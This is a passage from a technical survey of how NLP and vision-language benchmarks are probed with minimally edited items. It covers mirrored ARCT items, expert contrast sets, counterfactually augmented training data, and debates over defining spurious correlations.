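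But BERT scored lower than it would have by guessing on the mirrored items. A run that kept its 77% on the original items and guessed on the mirrored ones would score 63.5% on the combined set, and no run exceeded 53%. To score 53% overall with 77% on the originals, a run must get only about 29% of the mirrored items right, which means that it mostly gives the same answer to both versions of an item. A model would do this if it ignored the claim, or if it read the claim and the reason but skipped the word "not" in the claim. The balanced test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the 71% score from warrants alone makes the first more likely.

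Another reason for caution is that the training set has only 1,210 items, and five of the 20 runs on the original data failed to learn even those. Mirroring doubles the number of items but adds few new arguments, because each copy differs from its original by little more than a negation. Habernal and colleagues had also obtained chance results when they trained simpler models on mirrored data, and suggested that the items were too similar for those models to learn from. A model that scores at chance after such training may need more examples rather than a different design.

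Niven and Kao also do not report how people score on the mirrored items, some of which may be harder than the originals because the correct warrant can be a statement that the reader knows to be false. For these reasons, "learned nothing" is too strong a conclusion. But the experiments do show that the 77% score was no evidence of argument comprehension, and that comparing it with people's scores on the original test set was misleading.

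### Later models on the original items

In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, training GPT-2 on artificial arguments raised its accuracy on a general set of diagnostic NLI items by 5 to 17 points but did not raise it on ARCT. Choosing a warrant seems to depend more on knowing the subject than on recognising a valid pattern of inference.

Much larger models now do well on the original items. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 46 tasks involving arguments, without training them on those tasks. On ARCT, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 86.5 out of 100 from the instructions alone and 90.8 after seeing four solved examples. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 85.0 and 87.6. These are macro-F1 scores, which average the results for the two answers and are usually close to accuracy when both answers are about equally common.

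When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama's score fell to 54.9 and Qwen's to 67.3. Much of the drop may not reflect worse judgement about arguments. Across the reasoning tasks, Qwen often ran out of space before answering, and the researchers then assigned it a random answer. Llama sometimes ignored the required output format.

The high scores are unlikely to come from the word statistics that BERT learned. In the experiment, these models had no ARCT training set to learn them from, and four examples could hardly reveal that "not" is right 61% of the time. Contamination is possible, since the items have been public since 2018. The models could also prefer whichever warrant is true in the real world. Ajjour and colleagues list the input as a claim and two warrants, without the reason, so a high score may not require the full argument. The mirrored items would directly test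 whether a model chooses warrants by their plausibility, because negating the claim would make such a model fail almost every item it now answers correctly.

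## Near misses written by experts: contrast sets, 2020

Niven and Kao could mirror every ARCT item by rule because each item already contained a warrant for the opposite claim. Most benchmark items don't include such a counterpart, so someone who understands the task has to write the near misses by hand. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to grammatical analysis. They recommended that anyone publishing a new dataset do the same.

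### Gaps in the data

In the geometric argument for contrast sets, every possible item is a point on a plane, coloured by its gold label, and a winding line separates the two colours. If a dataset covered the plane evenly, a model would have to learn the winding line to score well. But writers' habits leave gaps in real datasets, so a straight line may separate the collected points just as well, because the regions where it is wrong are empty. The test set has the same gaps, so it does not expose the error. For example, a model that treats "sleeping" in an SNLI hypothesis as a sign of contradiction benefits from such a gap.

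Nobody can fill all the gaps, so Gardner and colleagues take single test items, which they call pivots, and write a few new items close to each one. For a pivot *x* and a measure of distance *d*, they define the local decision boundary as the set

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*},

which contains every item *x*′ within distance *ε* of the pivot, together with its gold label *y*′. So the "boundary" is really a labelled neighbourhood. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually one whose labels differ from the pivot's. A model *f* is consistent on the set if

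*f*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every (*x*′, *y*′) in *C*(*x*).

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which this holds. In the published scores, the model must also get the pivot right.

The neighbourhood resembles the epsilon-ball used for images, but the gold label can change inside it. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They let experts judge which edits are small instead of calculating *d*.

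### Writing the edits

The writer of one negative review in the IMDb collection of film reviews reports being "extremely tolerant" and feeling "quite sick by the end". Changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" makes the review positive. In MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, a sentence says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events.

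DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and questions about which event came first tend to list the events in the same order as the passage. The editors therefore changed "How many countries" to "Which countries" in some questions, so the answer became a list of names instead of a number. They also replaced "shortest" with "longest", swapped the dates of events and added steps to the reasoning.

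Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to write its contrast sets, because crowdworkers may not know which skills the dataset is meant to cover. The creators should first list those skills and then edit test items accordingly. They should not watch a model's answers as they write, since they might start targeting that model's weaknesses, but they can try a model on a handful of early edits. Ideally, the contrast sets would be released with the dataset, before anyone has built models for it. Gardner and colleagues wrote theirs for existing datasets, and they acknowledge that contrast sets written after a dataset's release may be biased by existing models.

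For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items. The film reviews took longer, about 70 hours for 588 reviews, including checking. Grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes per sentence, because few sentences could be changed in the desired way and the annotator had to analyse each sentence again after changing it.

### Scores on the ten datasets

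For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained a model at or near the state of the art on the original training set, which contained no edited items. The scoring rules differ between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Task | Edits per set | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
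| MC-TACO | judge how long or how often things happen | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | decide which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| ROPES | apply a passage about causes to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | answer questions that depend on whom a pronoun refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
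| BoolQ | answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | decide which of two events came first | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | decide whether a review is positive | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | decide whether an argument supports a claim | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

All ten models did worse on the edited items. To find out whether the edits had made the items harder, the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 items from each of four datasets, before and after editing. Nobody answered items from a set they had written.

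| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's loss | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

On IMDb, people did about equally well on the original and changed items, so greater difficulty cannot explain the model's drop in score. On Quoref, greater difficulty could explain nearly half of the drop. The human comparison does not include DROP or MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell most. It also does not show how ordinary readers would do, because the people tested were researchers in the field, who know what kinds of trick to expect.

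### How to read contrast consistency

A low consistency score can result from low accuracy alone, so it needs a baseline. The following calculation is not in the article but uses its published scores. Suppose each contrast set has a pivot and one edited item, and a model gets a share *a* of the pivots and a share *b* of the edited items right. If its errors on the two are independent, it gets both right in a share *ab* of the sets. The lowest possible share is *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), and the highest is the smaller of *a* and *b*.

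| | IMDb | UD English |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible consistency | 78.0% | 10.7% |
| Consistency if errors are independent | 79.0% | 29.8% |
| Reported consistency | 77.8% | 17.3% |
| Highest possible consistency | 84.2% | 46.0% |

The IMDb result is close to what independent errors would give, but it is also almost exactly the lowest possible value. It is 0.2 points below that minimum, perhaps because of rounding or small differences in which reviews were counted. When accuracy is this high, the two values are so close that the comparison can hardly distinguish them. The result means that BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Since there are only two labels, it must have given the same label to a review and its reversal in about 22% of the pairs.

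The parser got both versions of a sentence right far less often than it would have if its errors were independent. One pivot is "They demanded talks with local US commanders", in which "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version the phrase is "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded". Of the 150 pairs, the parser got 97 pivots, 69 edited sentences and 26 complete pairs right. It therefore got exactly one version right in 114 pairs, or 76%, compared with the 51% expected from independent errors. If the parser only ever chooses between two plausible words, it chose the same one both times in those 114 pairs.

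The parser's choice changed in about a quarter of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the words "demanded talks with" and almost never on what follows. "Almost never" is a little too strong, but the tendency is clear. A parser of the same design had scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis, but that test would probably not have revealed the fault, because any particular combination of words is rare in ordinary text.

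The calculation assumes that the accuracy scores and the consistency score cover the same items. Independence also requires all pairs to be equally hard. Some pairs are hard in both versions, which makes errors coincide and raises consistency above *ab*. Consistency below *ab* is therefore stronger evidence that a model gives a fixed answer than consistency above *ab* is that it understands the task.

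Consistency also falls as the sets get larger. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) allowed up to one, three or five edited questions per original question about a photograph. One model's accuracy stayed at 66% to 67%, but its consistency fell from 63.4% to 51.1% and then 46.1%. So the 30.1% for NLVR2, with two edits per set, is not directly comparable with the 77.8% for IMDb, with one. For DROP, an answer also counts towards consistency only if its F1 score is above 0.8, so a model can fail a set because of an answer that is mostly right.

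### Problems with expert edits

Experts can only edit for weaknesses they think of, and Gardner and colleagues accept that even experts will not find all the gaps. This is one reason passing is weaker evidence than failing. The items that experts choose may also be unusual. The parser placed 79% of all prepositions correctly in the original sentences but only 64.7% of those the experts picked for editing, so its consistency of 17.3% was measured on especially difficult sentences.

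Some edits to DROP questions deliberately made the task harder by adding a reasoning step, which seems to conflict with Gardner and colleagues' own advice that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges. But these edits were not the main reason for the low DROP score. In a sample of 100 edited questions, the model scored 67.5 where the editors had added a step, 53.2 where they had reversed the meaning of part of the question, and 47.3 where they had reordered events. Reordering events need not lengthen the reasoning, so the model's lowest score supports the view that it had relied on the usual order of events.

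Edits can also read unnaturally. One edited film review includes the phrase "a less than beautiful artistic act", though the original was hardly more fluent. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), language researchers judged whether edits followed a dataset's guidelines, and accepted 84.4% of the experts' DROP edits that added a reasoning step. Gill and colleagues consider the rejected edits valid too, and think the judges noticed small flaws because they saw each edit next to a simpler one written by a language model. An edit can also break a guideline and still have the right gold label, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many answers are wrong.

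A more serious problem is that editors also have habits, which can produce new artefacts. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives the example of ARO, a test in which a model has to choose the right caption for an image. Many of its altered captions are nonsensical, so a program can reject them for bad grammar or low probability without seeing the image. Gardner and colleagues keep the edited items out of the training data so that a model cannot learn the editors' habits from them. This does not help when a model has learned from other text which sentences are plausible. Requiring the model to get both versions right helps more, provided each sentence is correct for one image and wrong for another.

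### Generating contrast sets automatically

Gardner and colleagues thought it would be very hard to automate label-changing edits, because a program that can work out the new label can usually already do the task. Bitton and colleagues avoided this problem by using GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the picture, their properties and their positions. The tested model is given the picture but not the scene graph, while the editing program can look up the answer in the graph. If a picture has a fence near a puddle and no wall, the program can change "Is there a fence near the puddle?" to "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and the answer from "yes" to "no".

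They edited 29,000 questions this way, about 22% of the validation set. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 67.2% for LXMERT, the better of the two models, and from 64.9% to 51.5% for MAC. Crowdworkers' accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.3%, mostly because of mistakes in the scene graphs. When the program swapped the relation in a question, for instance "left" for "right", MAC's accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so MAC must often have kept its old answer.

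For text, *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), describes a program that analyses sentences with a hand-built grammar of English. The program changes the analysis, for instance by adding "may", and generates new sentences from the result. A language model then picks the most natural one. The program assigns new labels by simple rules. For example, if the new premise says only that Alice may be driving a car, it changes "entailment" or "contradiction" to "neutral". The program could transform only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI.

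The language model RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, got 90.9% of the original pairs right but only 15.1% after the program had added "may" to the premise. However, the program's rules make mistakes, and three experts who checked a sample agreed with only 76% of the labels that the rules had changed. After training on data that included transformed pairs, RoBERTa matched the program's label on 99.1% of the pairs with "may". If experts would reject a substantial share of those labels, the model has learned the program's rules, including their mistakes, and its score is not evidence of better inference.

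Language models can write more varied edits, but the resulting tests tend to be easier. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that classifiers often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test items. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write DROP-style questions and edits, then removed the invalid and ambiguous ones. OpenAI's o3-mini got 76% of the generated question pairs fully right, compared with 60% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 Turbo itself got 56% and 28% fully right, respectively.

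The comparison is somewhat uneven because DROP's question writers could submit only questions that the older system BiDAF failed to answer, while the generated questions had no such requirement. But Gill and colleagues saw a similar pattern for most models on CondaQA, a dataset about the implications of negation. There, Llama 3.3 was the most consistent of five models on the human-written sets and the least consistent on the generated ones.

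### Text models in 2025 and 2026

On the experts' DROP contrast set, Gill and colleagues measured a consistency of 53.5% for o3-mini and 35.5% for Llama 3.3, compared with 39.0% for the model that Gardner and colleagues tested. But the older model had trained on DROP, while the newer ones saw only three solved examples, so the newer models may have lost points for phrasing their answers differently. This set has no human consistency score, but there is one for CondaQA, where crowdworkers wrote three edited versions of each passage. People answered the question correctly for all four passages in 81.6% of cases, o3-mini in 45.9% and Llama 3.3 in 48.5%.

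Newer models handle some simple reversals well but can still be inconsistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 short logic questions, each with four variants. One variant reverses the answer by adding "not", and most of the others leave it unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of them. It got both the original and the reversed question right 94.6% of the time, but both the original and the contrapositive right only 72.4% of the time. A contrapositive turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A test made only of near misses would not have caught most of these failures, because they are cases of oversensitivity, in which the model changes its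 answer when the correct answer stays the same.

The reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right in 96.9% of cases, but more reasoning did not always help. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and Gu and Chen counted all 119 answers as wrong. They checked the questions themselves but did not test them on other readers, so it is unclear whether people would also have given that answer.

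### Models that answer questions about images

*NaturalBench* applies the same idea to photographs. Each group has two similar pictures and two questions, and the answer to each question differs between the pictures. A model that ignores the pictures cannot get a whole group right. Later results include models from 2025. The middle column below, which is not from the article, gives the share of groups a model would get fully right if its errors on the four picture-question pairs were independent.

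| | Single answers right | All four right, if errors are independent | All four right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 44.3% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 22.5% | 14.8% |

The scores of LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o fall below the values in the middle column, as expected of models that tend to repeat an answer whatever the picture shows. This tendency is much weaker or absent in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ordinary error rates are enough to explain their low group scores.

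A model that gives the same answer for two pictures may still distinguish between them. The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to each answer and adjusted the cut-off between them so that the model had to answer differently for the two pictures. The share of questions it got right for both pictures then rose from 65% to 94%. The probabilities had usually shifted in the right direction from one picture to the other, but often not by enough to change the answer.

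According to *CompoSET* (2026), the similar photographs paired in earlier benchmarks differ in 97% of their pixels on average, so they are not minimal edits, and a model could use a difference that has nothing to do with the question. The pairs in *CompoSET* differ in only one respect, such as an object's colour or position. Models that encode images and captions separately before matching them did badly on these pairs, even when they had seemed competent on less closely matched pairs.

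Small edits are most revealing when they contradict something familiar. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered images, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and the models counted correctly only 17.05% of the time on average. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) compared ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. The human scores rule out the explanation that the altered pictures were simply harder to read. Most of the models' errors matched the usual number, so the models were relying on learned associations instead of the picture, which is overstability.

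The weakness varies widely between models. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 93.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the picture agreed with common sense and 63.7% when it did not. On the same questions, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the unusual pictures, scoring 90.3% compared with 87.7% on the ordinary ones. On multiple-choice questions, it did worse on the unusual pictures, scoring 81.7% compared with 89.0%.

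## Reviews and sentence pairs edited to reverse the label, 2019

Experts wrote the 2020 contrast sets as tests. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had already paid crowdworkers to write more near misses, so that models could also train on them. Researchers call an original dataset combined with such edits counterfactually augmented data, because each edit shows what the text might have been if its label had been different.

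Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, after leaving out the longest 20%. For each review, two workers each wrote an edited version so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They approved neither version for 60 reviews, and kept one approved version, picked at random, for each of the other 2,440.

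The researchers also drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI. Workers made four edits to each pair, changing only the hypothesis or only the premise to fit each of the two other labels. One premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which is entailed, and to "The man wears bifocals", which is neutral.

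Three other workers checked the label of each edited pair, and the researchers resolved disagreements. This removed about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses the same collection, reports 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edits. Some of the approved labels are debatable. For example, "A woman is reading something about scissors" is labeled as contradicting "A woman uses a tool", though "neutral" seems defensible.

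The final data include edits by 518 of the 713 workers who took part. Workers earned $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, for a total of $10,778. In pilot studies, an edit took four to five minutes.

Two workers who edited the same review mostly changed different parts of it. Kaushik and colleagues found that, on average, both workers changed 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This share fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. There are therefore many ways to edit a review to reverse its label, and each worker produces only one.

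### Failure in both directions

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three classifiers, first on original reviews and then on edited ones. The support vector machine (SVM) adds up weights for single words, and the Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads a text in both directions.

| Training data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
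| Their 1,707 edited versions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

(The introduction to the article gives 81.7% instead of 81.5% for the Bi-LSTM trained on both.)

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews scored almost 24 points lower on the edited reviews than on the originals. This can't be mainly because the edited reviews are harder or badly written, since the Bi-LSTM trained on edited reviews got 89.1% of them right and only 62.5% of the originals. Each collection must contain patterns that predict its own labels and mislead a classifier on the other.

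Some of these patterns come from words that the editors did not change. Suppose that 100 original reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. If every editor reverses the label but keeps the word, 70 of the 100 edited reviews with "horror" are positive. A classifier that learns from one collection to predict the label from "horror" will be wrong more often than right on the other. In the combined collections, the word appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it does not help predict the label. The SVM treated words such as "horror" and "romantic" as strong clues when it was trained on one collection, but not when it was trained on both.

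A rule that used only untouched words would fall from 80% accuracy on the original reviews to 20% on the edited ones, because its predictions would stay the same while the labels reversed. The SVM fell only to 51%, so it must also have used words that the editors changed. To measure how well the untouched words predict the label, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either label, but the SVM trained on it still classified 57.8% of ordinary test reviews correctly, and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

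The editors' vocabulary introduced other patterns. They often made a review positive by inserting "great", "best" or "amazing". A classifier trained only on edited reviews can rely on such words and miss less obvious praise in the originals. The edits were also recognisable enough that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The high scores on edited reviews after training on both collections may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the editors' style, much as a system trained on AddSent's distractors learned patterns specific to AddSent.

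BERT lost only about five points on the edited reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because BERT had already been trained on much more text, in which the patterns in this collection may not have held.

### New premises for old hypotheses

BERT did worse on the edited sentence pairs. After training on all of SNLI, it got 90.4% of the original pairs right, 74.3% of those with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% of those with an edited premise. After training on only the 1,666 original pairs in the training set, it scored 72.2%, 59.5% and 39.7%.

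Editing the premise is the harder test because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to give the same answer as before. This classifier scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with edited premises, far below the 33% expected from guessing. Each hypothesis appears with two edited premises, one for each of the other two labels. If the classifier was right on the original pair, it is wrong on both edited pairs, and if it was wrong, it is right on one of them. Since it was wrong on 31% of the original pairs, its expected score is 31%/2 = 15.5%. BERT scored 54.3%, so it often used the premise, but it must also have relied on something that the new premises made misleading.

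Training on the edits reduced this reliance. BERT scored 64.6% on edited premises after training on 8,300 original and edited pairs, compared with 44.6% after training on as many ordinary SNLI pairs. On ordinary pairs, it scored lower when the training included edits, 73.5% compared with 77.8%. Recognising the editors' style is less likely to explain the improvement here than with the reviews, because BERT could hardly tell edited pairs from original ones.

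The failure in both directions appeared with edited premises but not with edited hypotheses. Training only on pairs with edited premises gave 66.3% accuracy on pairs of that kind and 50.6% on originals. Training only on pairs with edited hypotheses gave 71.9% on originals, about the same as training on half as many originals.

### When is a correlation spurious?

Researchers often call the patterns behind such failures spurious correlations. Kaushik and colleagues point out that ordinary statistics does not distinguish these from other correlations, since a classifier is supposed to use whatever predicts the label, so they use causality to draw the distinction. A feature is spuriously correlated with a label if the two occur together, for instance through a common cause, but changing the feature would not change which label is correct. For example, a beach in the background may help a classifier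 recognise a seagull, but the correct label would still be "seagull" if the background were a car park.

Near misses fit this definition well because the editor changes only what the label depends on. The definition requires someone to judge how changing a feature would affect the label, and in this study the crowdworkers made that judgement.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues define spurious correlations statistically instead. For a task with a set of labels *Y*, every word *w* should satisfy

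P(*y* | *w*) = 1/|*Y*| for every label *y*.

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and count any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a positive label. The word is common in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and looks at the context. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use the word, but not when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

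Their test for artefacts, described earlier for two labels, also works for the three labels of NLI. If a word occurs in 400 hypotheses and 200 of them are contradictions, its share is one half, compared with an expected third:

*z* = (1/2 − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/400) = 0.1667/0.0236 ≈ 7.1.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some will look unusual by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. The word in the example is an artefact by this standard. Since frequent words can reach the threshold with only a small bias, the test flags ordinary words that earlier searches missed. The two strongest signs of a neutral pair in SNLI are "for" and "to".

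Such small biases can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that was trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was 14.7 points higher for the high-*z* words for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that a single word is an unnatural input, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

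Their analysis also shows that, under strong simplifying assumptions, a set of edited items is free of single-word artefacts if the edits change the label half the time, whichever words the items contain. In the expert contrast set for IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals. In the set for BoolQ, about 43% of edits reversed the label for a typical word, and almost all the artefacts disappeared. The edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected always change the label, which helps explain why training on the edited reviews alone failed. Pooling them with the originals balances the words that editors leave alone, such as "horror", but not the words they insert. "Great" still predicts a positive review in the pooled data, which is an artefact by the statistical definition, although it is how the word should behave causally.

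### Replies to the statistical definition

Eisenstein shows with a toy grammar that the two definitions can disagree in either direction. If a pizza "was great", "was awful", "wasn't great" or "wasn't awful" equally often in a set of sentences, "great" appears as often in negative sentences as in positive ones, and so does "wasn't". No single word predicts the label, but swapping "great" for "awful", or "was" for "wasn't", reverses it.

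| Feature | Predicts the label alone? | Does changing it change the label? | Spurious by the causal definition | Spurious by the statistical definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", where reviewers like pizza | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "amazing" in ordinary reviews | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "wasn't" in the balanced sentences | no | yes | no | no |

Eisenstein argues that such perfect balance is very rare because each additional grammar rule adds another condition for it, so almost every word in real text will predict something. He recommends focusing on words like "pizza" in the first row, which predict the label even though changing them would not affect the label.

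This seems the better guide for perturbation tests, since an edit directly tests whether the label depends on a feature. The statistical test is still useful for screening, because a program can run it on every word in a dataset without anyone reading the items. Joshi and colleagues point out that neither definition suits words like "not" in NLI, because a model has to use them but should not rely on them alone.

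Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is not enough. They give a training set of four items:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes the statistical test. But a model can learn it by memorising pairs of words, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, one would have to balance pairs of words too, then groups of three, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest item is balanced, a model can no longer learn the task from the set. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing only the shorter combinations would be useful.

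They also doubt that full balancing is desirable, because it would discourage a model from learning defaults, such as that people are usually pleased to receive a gift or that elephants are usually taller than zebras. Readers need these defaults because texts leave most of their context unstated. This argument applies more strongly to training data than to tests, since a test can include a disappointing gift to check whether a model follows the text when it departs from the default, while the training data keep the default.

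### Does training on edits help on other data?

If the causal argument is right, a model trained on edited pairs should also do better on data from elsewhere, where the old patterns may not hold. Kaushik and colleagues tested this for sentiment by training five models on either a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews or 3,400 originals, then testing them on data from three outside sources. Training with edits gave the higher score in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy was 85.1% with edits and 80.0% without on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% and 79.3% on Twitter posts, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

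The result did not carry over to NLI. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MNLI, whose premises come from other sources. The model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 original pairs helped, but so did adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

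RoBERTa trained with edits scored lower on one diagnostic set than RoBERTa trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The items in this set add "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Huang and colleagues also found less variety in the edited data, which had 42,500 different runs of four words compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. An edit repeats most of its original, so it adds fewer new phrases than a new item would. If an edit takes a worker as long to write as a new item, as other research had suggested, there is little reason to prefer edits for training. They still recommend edits for tests.

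Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that examples edited to reverse the label can fail to teach the task because people don't vary their edits enough. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis that the two children are "eating something" to "drinking something". Only the verb differs between the two hypotheses, so every other word occurs with both labels. A model can learn from this to rely on the verb and ignore the number, and will then miss the contradiction if "two" becomes "three".

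They make the argument precisely with a linear model. Some features really determine the label, but the edits change only part of them. The features that nobody edits look just like irrelevant ones, so the model gives them too little weight. Under simplifying assumptions, training with edits is worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than

(1 + √13)/6 ≈ 77%

of the useful signal, measured by its squared size.

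To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions, all edited in the same way. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
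| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type and hurt with the others. This supports the theory, although edits that replaced whole phrases, a broader category, transferred much better. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of items fixed.

The benefit also depended on the amount of data and on the model. On MNLI, the edited data helped more than ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 items. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while the better-trained RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A model that has learned more from other text seems to benefit less from the contrast between original and edited items, and to lose more from the lack of variety.

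Joshi and He also confirmed the suspicion about negation. Hypotheses with a negation were more often contradictions in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI pairs. On MNLI items where a negated hypothesis is not a contradiction, a model trained with edits scored 55.7%, while one trained without them scored 63.3%. Adding "no" is an easy way to turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction, so workers who edit sentences have much the same habit of adding negations as workers who write them from scratch.

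### Edits written by language models

If narrow human edits are the problem, a program might supply more varied ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used versions of GPT-2 that were each trained on text of only one sentiment. The models had to keep the main things mentioned in a review sentence, such as "film" and "source material", but could otherwise rewrite it freely. Classifiers trained with these looser edits did better on almost every test than those trained with minimal automatic edits. They also did better than classifiers trained with the crowdworkers' edits on most tests from outside film reviewing. Classifiers trained with the crowdworkers' edits still did better on tests that people had edited.

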